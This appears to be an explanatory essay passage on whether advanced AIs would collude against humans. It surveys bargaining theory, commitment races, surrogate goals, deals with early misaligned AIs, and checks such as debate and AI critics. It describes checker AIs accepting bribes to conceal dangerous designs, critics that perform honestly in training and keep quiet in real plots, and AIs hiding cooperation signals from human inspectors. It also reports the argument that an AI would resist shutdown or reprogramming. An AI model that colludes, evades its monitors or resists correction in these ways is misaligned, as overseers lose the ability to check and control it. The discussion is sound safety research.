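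The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can give different splits when the two sides are different. Suppose the plan is certain to work and neither AI would get anything without a deal. The designer values every part of the universe equally, while the checker values its share at the square root of the share's size. Nash's solution gives the checker a third, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 38%. Each solution follows from a short list of principles that sound reasonable, so two very intelligent AIs could sincerely adopt different ones. If the designer insists on the 67% it gets under Nash's solution and the checker insists on its 38%, their claims add up to 105% of the universe.

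### Commitment races

A bargainer who can't back down may do better than one who can. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), a paper on games in which players commit to conditional choices, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea, in 1956, that an irreversible commitment can work as a threat. The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

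In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AIs could end up in this position. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past bad behaviour created the options they face. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and will give in to any threat they believe. Each therefore wants to commit to a demand before the others do, and this contest is called a commitment race.

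An agent can be first without committing earlier in time, as long as it commits before it learns or works out what the other has committed to. An AI that thinks for longer may discover that the other has committed to an outrageous demand, and it will then have an incentive to accept. So each AI has a reason to commit before it has thought very much.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each think briefly about game theory and rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One treats any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give as bullying, while the other sets its threshold by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and become locked in all-out war, although both had only meant to protect themselves.

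Kokotajlo answers the objection that no superintelligence would be so stupid by arguing that the race pushes AIs to commit while they are still young and haven't thought the matter through. Human societies see fairly few devastating threats, but he points out that an AI could make itself carry one out just by altering its code, and others could find its commitment easier to believe than a human's. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, and he doesn't regard disaster as the default outcome.

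Yudkowsky replied that only agents who behave like idiots when they meet a committed opponent would have such races. Suppose he and another person have $10 to divide. He considers $5 each fair, but the other person demands $6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing. He would accept with probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then average slightly less than $5, so they would gain nothing by demanding $6, no matter when they committed to it.

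The same policy would help the AIs whose claims add up to 105% of the universe. The checker thinks the designer deserves about 62%, but the designer demands 67%. If the checker accepts slightly less than 93% of the time, the designer averages just under 62%, so it gains nothing by asking for more than the checker thinks fair. The deal would fail about 7% of the time, which is much better than a certain war.

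But the other side could use a similar policy to reward or punish the checker for the idea of fairness it uses. One critic in the discussion asked why we should expect superintelligences to settle this in compatible ways. An AI that initially believed most others would predict its behaviour and adapt to it would have reason to be stubborn, and refusing its demands would leave the refuser worse off too. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid rewarding such stubbornness. The critic agreed that they could avoid it, but saw no argument that they probably would.

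Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without making much progress, and he wasn't sure it had a good solution even in theory. He could see how Yudkowsky's policy worked in one game but not how to build it into a general decision theory. He thought the best anyone can do might be to race to make good commitments while limiting the damage. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing what a solution should look like.

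Kokotajlo accepts that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well. He worries that people will build AIs that aren't, or that an AI will pick up a crude idea of rationality early on and be caught in a race before it can improve. He still expects most AIs to manage at least as well as humans, who squabble and sometimes fight but usually end up with norms and governments. An AI might do better if it puts off thinking about other AIs' possible commitments until it has a better theory of bargaining.

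The April 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed that an AI could resist others' influence by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author added that he had found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. He now claims only that his method might stop a small overlap between two AIs' demands from escalating into disaster.

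### Threats

Some demands in a negotiation are just honest statements about the alternatives. In 1984 Parfit distinguished a warning, which would hurt only the listener if the speaker carried it out, from a threat, which would hurt both. Suppose the plan has a 50% chance of working, *r* is 0.05, and the checker says it will report the design unless it gets 80% of the universe. If the designer has offered 5%, reporting is better for the checker than accepting, so the checker is giving a warning. If the designer has offered 50%, reporting would hurt them both, so the checker is making a threat.

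Parfit's remedy was to become someone who visibly ignores threats, since nobody gains by threatening such a person. In his example of how this can go wrong, a man with a bomb has enslaved you, and you escape by making yourself ignore threats. One day he forgets this and threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. You ignore him, and he sets off the bomb. Parfit thought it rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it here, much as critics of FDT say about similar cases.

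Another approach is to make threats less destructive when they do occur. An AI adopts a surrogate goal, something harmless that it comes to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the approach in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently.

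For example, a paperclip maximiser could change itself so that it minds a rival printing a particular meaningless number as much as it minds losing a factory. The rival might then threaten to print the number, which takes fewer resources than attacking a factory. If the AI gives in as often as before, the rival loses nothing by switching threats. If the AI refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the factory survives.

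This works only if the rival believes the new goal is genuine, the AI gives in as often as before, and neither side becomes greedier because a breakdown would do less harm.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain. Whatever the agents would otherwise have done, the change makes none of them worse off and sometimes makes some of them better off. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea for people who send representatives to negotiate and can't assign probabilities to what those representatives will do. For example, two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, with each party's chance of getting the territory the same as it would have been in the war.

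DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply this to programs that read each other's code. In their opening example of how such programs can fail to agree, two AIs are arranging a meeting for their owners. Each owner gets 3 if the meeting is in their own favorite slot and 1 if it is in the other's favorite. A third slot gives them 1 each, and both get 0 if the AIs don't agree on a slot.

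Each AI thinks the other will probably submit a program that demands its own favourite slot but gives way to an opponent that never would. The best reply is a program that never gives way. If both AIs reason this way, both submit such a program and they fail to meet. The programs can read each other perfectly, but each AI chose its program before it could see the other's.

To reduce the damage, DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default. When it meets another renegotiation program, it works out what the two defaults would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. In the meeting game, both might propose the third slot. The AIs lose no bargaining power by agreeing to renegotiate, provided others don't treat them worse for being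 willing to do so.

But this can bring back the original problem, because the AIs may disagree about which improvement to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player can add outcomes that guarantee the other at least the lowest payoff it would receive in any efficient outcome, without expecting to lose by doing so. In the meeting game that payoff is 1 each, so the AIs always meet.

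Offering this much is safe because a stubborn opponent gets only what it could have had by accepting the efficient outcome it liked least.

The theorem doesn't require the players to have correct beliefs about each other or a shared idea of fairness, and it extends to more than two players. It assumes that the players read each other's code exactly, know each other's payoffs and choose their programs at the same time. Each player must also be certain that the others won't punish it for adding the extra outcomes, and must prefer to add them when it expects no gain or loss from doing so.

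Even with these assumptions, the guarantee is weak when two AIs are dividing a universe. One efficient outcome gives everything to the designer, so the checker's guaranteed minimum is nothing. A paperclip maximiser gets the same if both AIs are destroyed. The theorem rules out conflicts that would be worse for an AI than complete surrender, but it doesn't guarantee that the designer and checker will reach a deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players can fail to improve on the minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

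The designer may not know the checker's *r* either, which conflicts with the assumption that players know each other's payoffs. A checker that expects 0.05 from reporting could claim to expect 0.2. If the plan has a 50% chance of working, it could then say it needs at least 40% of the universe. If the designer assumes this is a bluff and offers 30%, a checker that really does expect 0.2 will report. Earlier work by DiGiovanni and Clifton covers games with private information that programs can disclose conditionally. DiGiovanni and colleagues think safe Pareto improvements should be possible in such games too, but they leave the construction to future research.

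Finding a safe Pareto improvement can also be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They found efficient ways to decide whether such an improvement exists in some cases, but in others the question is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large game. A superintelligence might still solve the problem well enough in the games it actually plays.

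The Center on Long-Term Risk published a new research agenda on the subject in April 2026, after a workshop on how AI companies could make these improvements more likely, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. The group expects capable AIs to use them by default, but worries that an AI, or the people who train it, might make an early commitment that rules them out. For example, developers might strictly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The group also hasn't settled how to stop AIs from demanding more once they expect a failed negotiation to do less harm.

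If the AIs can't agree before the inspection, the checker reports the design, as the people relying on it intended. But the AIs don't need to settle everything by then. In the example with a range from 10:90 to 90:10, the designer only has to commit to giving the checker slightly more than 10%, and the two can argue about the rest once people can no longer stop them. If that argument led to a war, people would be caught in it.

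## Why humans might be left out of the agreement, or let in

In Yudkowsky's example, the designer offers half the universe to the checker and nothing to the people who built them both. The designer could have made those people an offer too, since they also have a say in whether anyone builds the nanotechnology. Yudkowsky only hints in item 34 at why it wouldn't, but he gave a fuller answer in his debate with Drexler.

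An agent that cooperates conditionally needs its partner's choice to depend on its own. Two superintelligences can arrange this if each can estimate what the other will do. Humans can't estimate a superintelligence's choice well enough, so they are about as likely to cooperate with one that will defect as with one that won't. In the earlier calculation, this makes *c* and *d* equal, so the superintelligence always does better by defecting. Yudkowsky says an agent must be able to model the others to join a coalition of LDT agents, but it doesn't need similar goals.

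He added that people who could model AIs this well wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of several AIs. They could negotiate with one or, better still, build one they knew would cooperate.

### A bargain with an AI in a box

Nate Soares developed the argument in a 2022 essay answering people who hoped that an AI following LDT would leave humanity a few stars out of a general spirit of cooperation. He argues that LDT agents aren't friendly by nature. If someone fills the closed box in Newcomb's problem without predicting the agent's choice, an LDT agent takes both boxes. It also defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. Soares allows an exception if most of the opponents the agent expects to meet would punish it for exploiting rocks, but he doubts that they would. A paperclip maximiser gives something up only if it ends up with more paperclips than it would otherwise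 have had.

Suppose people have a paperclip maximiser locked in a box and offer it something it wants, its release, in return for half the universe. Soares expects that a real AI would hack or manipulate its way out, or that some bureaucracy would release it because a competitor was close behind. Even if neither happens, the people have to decide whether to believe its promise to share. They might study it, estimate a 50% chance that it will keep the promise, and release it because a quarter of the universe on average is better than what they expect from the next AI. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, and it would keep the whole universe.

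Let *h* be the probability that people release an AI that will keep its promise, and *t* the probability that they release one that won't. Keeping the promise is worth *h*/2 to the AI and breaking it is worth *t*, so the AI does better by being honest only if *h* is more than twice *t*. This is the same problem as Parfit's desert rescue, but the driver in that story could detect lies with 99% accuracy.

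People could make honesty more attractive to an AI by asking for less. If they want only 1% of the universe, an AI does better by being honest whenever *t* is below 99% of *h*. If they want a single star system, which Soares puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, almost any ability to tell the two kinds of AI apart should be enough to make honesty the better choice.

Soares replies that the AI can look back at how people examined it. If they looked in the wrong place, their decision didn't depend on whether this particular AI would keep the agreement, even if they are better than chance at judging AIs in general. To act on that conclusion with a star system at stake, the AI would need evidence about as strong as 80 coin tosses all landing heads, which he thinks a superintelligence could get. He concedes that humans could more easily get a small share from an AI whose goal benefits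 little from extra resources after a certain point.

An AI can also be trustworthy to other AIs while being treacherous to humans. Soares imagines one that hides a password in an obscure part of its mind and cooperates only with those who can find it. Another superintelligence can read the password and know that the AI will cooperate, while humans see a mind that looks mostly sensible, with a few parts they don't understand. This adds a mechanism that item 34 lacked, by which the AIs' agreement could include exactly those who can read an AI's code.

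People who could read the AI's thoughts would still have to specify what they wanted done with their half, and the AI's own concepts would have to match what they meant. Another AI nearing completion might also offer the boxed AI a better deal than the humans could. Soares thinks anyone able to overcome all these problems could probably build an AI that wanted to help in the first place.

The boxed AI is an especially hard case, though. It makes one exchange, it performs last, and by then nobody can make it perform.

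### Trade while people can still enforce it

People trade with companies and strangers whose minds they can't read. They pay on delivery, go to court, or rely on the other side wanting more business. At first, people will also own the data centres and power stations that AIs run on, and will be able to switch the AIs off. Under these conditions, even if humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, as item 34 claims, they may still be able to trade with it in ordinary ways.

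Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that present law makes such trade nearly impossible. An AI is its developer's property, and a developer will want to shut down or reprogram an AI that doesn't share its goals. The AI expects this and has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act against it. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by trying to disable the other. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything. A right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because people can't credibly promise to honour it as AIs become more capable.

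They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But humans and AIs could make billions of smaller exchanges, such as computing power for a cancer cure, and the value of future exchanges would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. The game then becomes what economists call a stag hunt. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, but peace is one too, and it leaves both sides better off. The AIs would also have something to lose, so fines and bans could deter them.

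This requires people to have something worth buying even after AIs can do every job better. Salib and Goldstein think they might, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers, and which was short of computer chips, could pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for primes. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy, so if the AI were short of energy, it would do better to take the power supply and let them starve.

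So trade needn't end when AIs reach some particular level of intelligence. Salib and Goldstein concede, however, that no cooperation is possible at the limit of AI power, because an AI that could defeat people with almost no losses, and had no use for their work, would attack whether or not it had rights. They think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, able to win before people could destroy the resources it wanted. But that is roughly what Yudkowsky means by a superintelligence. He mainly disagrees with them about whether there will be a long period in which AIs are dangerous but still have reasons to trade.

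Coordination between AIs could shorten that period. Salib and Goldstein oppose letting AIs copy themselves freely, because an AI that could easily coordinate with its many copies might lose its incentive to keep the peace. The same should apply to different AIs that can rely on each other.

Suppose each of twenty AIs would have a 1% chance of taking the whole universe if it attacked alone. Each would then prefer any guaranteed share above 1% to attacking, so people could satisfy all twenty with just over a fifth of the universe. Now suppose the twenty would have a 99% chance if they attacked together and split the universe equally. Each could then expect 4.95%, so people would have to give up more than 99% to prevent an attack, even though each AI is no more capable on its own and no less willing to trade than before.

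People could try to preserve their leverage. Salib and Goldstein suggest limits on AIs' self-improvement, an off switch that works at least some of the time, or an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs seized power. Losing the chips would hurt AIs much more than people, but it would hurt both, so the automatic system is a threat in Parfit's sense, and Soares expects LDT agents to ignore threats. He is less sure how they would respond to someone who would carry out the threat whether or not it worked. The automatic system comes close to that case, provided the AIs can't disable it first.

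### Offers to early AIs

Other researchers want people to start bargaining before AIs are strong enough to demand much. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with misaligned AIs that have little chance of taking over, in which people would pay them to help prevent later takeovers by more dangerous AIs.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes the usual form of such a deal. The AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People promise to compensate it later if they can verify that it complied and that it will spend the payment acceptably.

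Here it is the AI that has trouble verifying. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what an AI sees, so it may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. If it thinks there is only a one in four chance that people will keep their promise, they have to promise four times as much as they would if it were certain. Giving the AI wide access to the internet might help, because people would find it harder to fake everything it saw. A developer can easily forge an email from someone the AI has reason to trust, but a live video call is harder to fake. However, that much access also makes the AI harder to contain.

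The forum post *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, so that less depends on anyone's long-term promises. Its assessment of the credibility problem is more hopeful than Redwood's.

In item 35's scenario, people could use a deal to outbid the designer. Suppose the checker would get nothing for reporting a bad design unless people promised it a reward. If they promise it 1% of the universe and it thinks there is a 50% chance they will keep the promise, the promise is worth an expected 0.5% of the universe. That beats the designer's offer of half the universe if the designer's plan has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. If the plan has a 30% chance, people would have to promise more than 30% of the universe. Bribery therefore works best on AIs whose plots would probably fail anyway, but those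 are the AIs that researchers would be dealing with at first.

An AI may also have trouble proving that the information it offers is true. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* noted that an AI paid to admit that it is misaligned may have no evidence that would convince a sceptic, and suggested paying something for the admission and more for good evidence. An AI that checks a design can prove its claim more easily, because it can point to the fault.

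Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about what a deal with an AI would look like and whether the idea is worth considering. Nardo distinguishes between an AI believing a promise and being motivated by it. Even if the promise did motivate the AI, the AI would have to expect people to still be able to keep it. An AI that expected other AIs to take over before 2028 would have little reason to wait for its compensation.

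### An AI that nobody can punish

Once people can no longer enforce anything, a powerful AI might still spare them because they are useful. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. If governments can credibly punish theft, the superintelligence buys the zinc. If governments can't, but people can move to a rival AI's territory, the superintelligence takes only a moderate amount so that people stay.

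With no rival to flee to, people depend on the AI's interest in what they will produce later. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything now, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, *T* what it gets each year by taking a moderate tax, and *δ* how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. Thompson, an economist, shows that it prefers to tax when

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

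Suppose plunder yields 100 tonnes of zinc this year and 20 in every later year, because people have lost the means and the motive to produce more, while taxation yields 60 every year. The AI will tax if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

In the last model, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People produce just enough to live on unless the AI pays them in advance. A fairly patient AI does pay, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. Thompson concludes that full predation requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is short-sighted.

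Collusion between AIs directly affects the second condition, and Thompson lists it among the things that could leave people with nowhere to go. If twenty superintelligences cooperate as item 34 predicts, they don't compete to attract people, who are then protected only by the AIs' patience and by their own ability to withhold work.

Both depend on the AIs needing that work. Suppose machines could supply 70 tonnes a year once the people were gone. Plunder would then yield 100 tonnes followed by 70 every year, which beats a tax of 60 no matter how patient the AI is. A more patient AI would also be more willing to build the machines. Thompson again appeals to comparative advantage, since the AI may have better uses for its computing power than mining. But people also use land and energy, and an AI that wanted those might still prefer to replace the people. Thompson suggests that people could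 bribe a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage it does, though it is hard to see what they would offer.

The favourable outcomes in these models can still be unpleasant. Thompson's untouchable AI rules as a "rational autocrat", and the same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy because healthy people work better. People would then survive without being party to the AIs' agreement.

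In July 2022, the blogger Peter McCluskey answered items 34 and 35 with examples of weaker groups that get along with stronger ones. Cats have trained people to feed them and take them to the vet, but people also coordinate to have cats spayed, and cats have no influence over that. The Amish negotiate lower medical fees because they can credibly promise not to sue. They are thriving in North America, though they couldn't preserve their culture in Europe.

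McCluskey was also responding to the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, whose authors hope that many different AIs will check each other as the branches of the American government do. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between their view and Yudkowsky's, but couldn't tell which was closer. He thought AIs would probably cooperate better with each other than with people, but were unlikely to merge their goals while they were only about as intelligent as humans. In the meantime, he thought, people might have enough bargaining power to get some of their values into whatever the AIs eventually agree to pursue. He found this hard to analyse and was nervous about it, noting that a balance of power among humans doesn't do much for chimpanzees.

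### AIs that bargain for people

People's values could also enter the agreement through an AI that already shares them. The commenter who compared AI coalitions to the Axis powers thought it unrealistic that none of twenty AIs would be even partly aligned with human interests. If AIs can read each other's goals, he argued, the ones that care about people can find each other and form a coalition against the rest. Flaws in their values might partly cancel out. For example, if one wanted to preserve people but abolish pleasure, and another wanted to preserve people but increase pleasure, they could compromise by preserving people and leaving pleasure alone.

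He saw a precedent in the Second World War, when the democracies formed the stronger alliance. Another participant objected that the Soviet Union contributed most to defeating Germany in Europe, and that democracies still cooperate with autocracies when it suits them. If AIs also choose their allies for strength, an AI that cares about people might join the paperclip maximisers.

That could still be good for people. Suppose one of twenty equally powerful AIs cares about them, and all twenty agree to divide the universe equally. The AI that cares gets 5%, and because the Earth is a tiny part of the universe, it could probably give up some of its share to keep the Earth safe. It might have to give up more if the others needed the Earth's materials first, or feared that the people living there would build more AIs. This reply to Yudkowsky doesn't require humans to have any leverage or to understand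 the negotiations.

Humans acting for themselves would be much less attractive allies. The commenter who hoped for a coalition of caring AIs accepted that if AIs became far better than people at modelling each other, people would probably have too little power to matter as partners. He also put little weight on a future where human civilisation stays in charge and uses AIs as services. One of his opponents still pictured the twenty AIs killing everyone and dividing the universe, though he might like a small part of what they built.

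Somebody would also have to produce the AI that cares. Soares considers whether training might make AIs kind without anyone quite planning it, and thinks achieving this is about as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. McCluskey imagines a very large number of equally powerful AIs, each with an approximate version of human values. Their consensus would match what people want if their errors were independent, but he thinks it wildly optimistic to expect mostly independent errors.

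Soares describes an error that all twenty AIs might share. People labelling examples of good and bad behaviour sometimes label something good when it only looks good. An AI trained on those labels could learn to produce whatever people would call good, including things that would horrify them if they understood. If all the AIs learned from such labels, they could agree perfectly about what to do for humanity and all be wrong in the same way.

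## Whether schemes that set AIs against each other depend on the AIs' incentives

In the calculations so far, the checker already has its own goal and weighs the designer's offer against what it would get for reporting, so people have to offer it more than the designer does. But people can also train a checker, and training changes what an AI does even if nobody knows what it wants. Christiano thinks this undermines the argument of item 35.

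### Debate, critics and auditors

In AI debate, two AIs argue about a question in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so if the AIs cared only about their scores, they would be in a constant-sum game and have nothing to gain by cooperating. The judge may know too little to answer the question alone, but proponents hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one against an equally able opponent, so that honest debaters usually win.

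A simpler scheme trains an AI to criticise another AI's proposals. The critic describes any faults it finds, and its score goes up when people agree that a fault is real. People may recognise a fault once the critic points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls such schemes "AI checks and balances" in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to steal the money, and the child can't tell which. But the child could have the applicants assess each other, and might then only need to check a few basic facts.

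Similarly, AIs could criticise each other's plans or audit each other at random for signs of deception. Training might reward an ordinary AI for any answer that people like, but reward the auditor for showing that a well-liked answer is misleading. Karnofsky cites an early experiment in which an AI trained to criticise its own answers helped people rate those answers more accurately.

He also explains why such an AI might do its job even if it had a secret goal. An AI that notices a weakness in some software could keep quiet about it until it can exploit it. But if its training rewards only finding and patching weaknesses, reporting this one earns it more reward than almost anything else it could do. If several AIs have this job, and each must find weaknesses the others missed to get even a moderate score, keeping quiet may also achieve nothing, because another AI may report the same weakness.

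Karnofsky thinks the schemes could fail because the AIs coordinate, or because their arguments become too hard for people to judge. Item 35 concerns only coordination.

### Selection instead of incentives

In disagreement 24 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that Yudkowsky's argument is about AIs' incentives, which realistic proposals mostly don't rely on. They can rely instead on gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve its score. Developers can keep searching this way until they have an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, without having to offer it anything in return.

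Christiano then accuses Yudkowsky of switching between two claims: that AIs will cooperate with each other, and that the activities people can verify, and so select for by gradient descent, won't work as checks. Yudkowsky's argument needs both. If the AIs are rivals, they will expose each other for their own reasons. If training reliably produces good critics, it doesn't matter that a critic would have gained by keeping quiet. Someone who gave each claim an independent 80% chance of being true should give Yudkowsky's argument only a 64% chance.

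Christiano says he may be misreading item 35, which might be a response to suggestions from people on the internet rather than to the schemes researchers are exploring. He still thinks Yudkowsky is answering fairly weak versions of the idea.

The 64% applies only to the argument from collusion. If people can't tell a good objection from one that merely sounds good, training will select for objections that sound good, and the check will fail even if the AIs don't collude. Refuting item 35 would therefore not show that debate works.

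Christiano acknowledges that selection can be hard, and in a footnote he lists ten difficulties that he considers as serious as Yudkowsky's. One is that it's very hard to set up a game in which no strategy does better than honesty. He also notes that an AI trained on human judgements will eventually learn the judges' mistakes, and that some harmful actions have no consequences people could recognise for many years. Still, he is more hopeful about human judges than Yudkowsky is, arguing that in almost every field of research, checking a result is much easier than producing it. In item 30, Yudkowsky argues that this won't be enough, because no output that people could check would be powerful enough to save the world.

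### Competing in training and colluding later

Gradient descent can select only for what an AI does during training. Consider three critics that are equally good at finding faults:

| Policy | Dangerous fault in a training example | Dangerous fault in a real plot | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | Reports it | Reports it | Full |
| Never report a dangerous fault | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Reduced |
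| Keep quiet only when a plot could succeed | Reports it | Keeps quiet | Full |

Training will remove the critic that never reports a dangerous fault, provided somebody knows that the training examples contain such faults. It can't separate the honest critic from the one that waits for its chance, because both get the same scores. To get the honest critic, people need either training examples that a critic can't distinguish from a real plot or some reason to think that training rarely produces the critic that waits.

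Christiano agrees that such a critic is possible. He agrees with Yudkowsky that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward. He adds that, above some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence. A high score is then weak evidence about what a critic will do once it has a better way to get what it wants.

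Realistic examples would help even if the checker did want to collude. In the earlier notation, reporting a bad design is worth *r* to the checker, *s* is its promised share, and *q* is the probability that the offer is genuine and the plan succeeds. Let *m* be the probability the checker assigns to the design being real rather than a test. If it keeps quiet in a test, its developers retrain it and it gets nothing. Keeping quiet is therefore worth *mqs*, and the checker colludes only if *mqs* > *r*.

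Suppose the offer is half the universe and *q* is 0.2. If *r* is 0.05, the checker colludes only if it thinks the design is more likely real than not. If *r* is 0.001, it colludes if it thinks the chance is above 1%, so to prevent this people would need over 99 convincing tests for every real case.

Convincing tests are hard to make. A checker that recognises the real opportunity can set *m* close to 1, and the tests then don't affect its decision. People would find it particularly hard to fake a nanotechnology blueprint well enough to fool an AI that understands the subject better than they do.

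A commenter on Drexler's post argued that training itself would prevent this sort of calculation. The AI sees only the current question and can't know whether a wrong answer will change its weights. Considering whether to deceive on a given question uses capacity that could go toward answering it correctly, so training would tend to remove the habit. This argument is plausible for a small network that answers short questions, but less convincing for a large one, which has capacity to spare and needs to understand its own situation for much of its other work.

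Christiano has a better argument, which is that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so gradient descent selects strongly against AIs that conceal their abilities and lie in wait. He also expects training to continue as AIs gradually become more intelligent, so there would be many slightly weaker critics before there was one able to judge nanotechnology. Some of them might try to collude and fail, and researchers could learn from that. He thinks people can study in advance how an AI might change its behaviour to look more aligned than it is.

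The argument is strong against a critic that always holds back, but a critic that does so only once, when it matters most, loses almost nothing in training. Similarly, another commenter in the 2022 debate thought the main worry about collusion was that an AI's behaviour might become so well optimised that observers could no longer learn anything from it about what the AI would do in other circumstances. Other AIs would then need to look inside the network, just as people would.

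A critic that exposes faults out of habit doesn't need to want to expose the designer, as long as the habit holds in the one case where the critic has most to gain by dropping it. But whether the habit holds may well depend on what the critic wants.

### Research or manipulation

Christiano's disagreement 25 is about whether humans can usefully judge debates between AIs. He reads Yudkowsky as saying that any AI capable of world-changing engineering will also be so good at manipulating people that such debates are pointless.

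Christiano replies that if AIs had roughly the human mix of abilities, they would become superhuman at research and at persuasion at about the same time, and either could come first. He gives reasons to expect research to come first if that is what developers want. Developers will train the AIs mainly to do research and give them tools designed for it. Large groups of AIs will work on research together, whereas manipulation is often the work of a single AI trying to win a debate. He also believes, very weakly, that AIs will have a natural advantage in research because it is so far from anything humans are adapted to do.

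These are reasons to expect training for research to produce a good researcher before a good manipulator. But training for debate rewards an AI for convincing a judge. Suppose two debaters can each make an honest case or a misleading one, and an honest case beats a misleading one with probability *w*. When both make the same kind of case, each wins half the time.

| | Against an honest opponent | Against a misleading opponent |
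|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with an honest case | 1/2 | *w* |
| Chance of winning with a misleading case | 1 − *w* | 1/2 |

Training will push both debaters towards honesty if *w* is above one half, because honesty then wins more often against either kind of opponent, and towards misleading the judge if *w* is below one half. A scheme can therefore work well with a judge who gets 55% of such debates right, but with one who gets 45% right, the AIs get worse the longer they train. The debaters don't have to cooperate for this to happen, since each is doing its best to beat the other.

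Judges could also be above one half on ordinary questions and below it on the questions that matter most, which they know least about. Christiano's reasons for expecting research ability to come first don't settle whether a judge will be above or below one half.

### Drexler's conditions for collusion

Eric Drexler wants to prevent collusion mainly through the conditions under which AIs work. He treats each AI as an actor that might collude if it could, so he accepts more of Yudkowsky's premises than Christiano does. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent with goals. Section 20 argues that people can readily avoid collusion among "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, even if the oracles are superintelligent. Drexler adapted the section for *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he recalls that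 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea in about 1990.

He lists six conditions that tend to make collusion easier and six opposite ones that tend to disrupt it. He also argues that developers would often choose the disruptive ones for practical reasons.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | Practical reason to choose the harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs | Competing proposals improve the answers |
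| A plot can survive some refusals | One refusal ruins the plot | Any of several critics can catch a bad answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
| Any AI can communicate with any other | A few limited channels | The parts depend less on each other |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility | Fixed models with no memory give stable results |
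| Everyone knows the circumstances | The AIs lack that shared knowledge | Each AI needs only the information for its task |

These are sensible precautions against a price-fixing ring, but some of them do much less against AIs that cooperate in the way Yudkowsky has in mind. The twins in the earlier dilemma cooperate if they follow EDT or LDT, even though they can't communicate and choose only once, so limiting AIs' communication or restricting them to single decisions wouldn't prevent this kind of cooperation. Reasoning differently, or not knowing whom they are dealing with, would prevent it.

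Adding more AIs also helps only if they decide independently, as in the earlier calculation for twenty of them.

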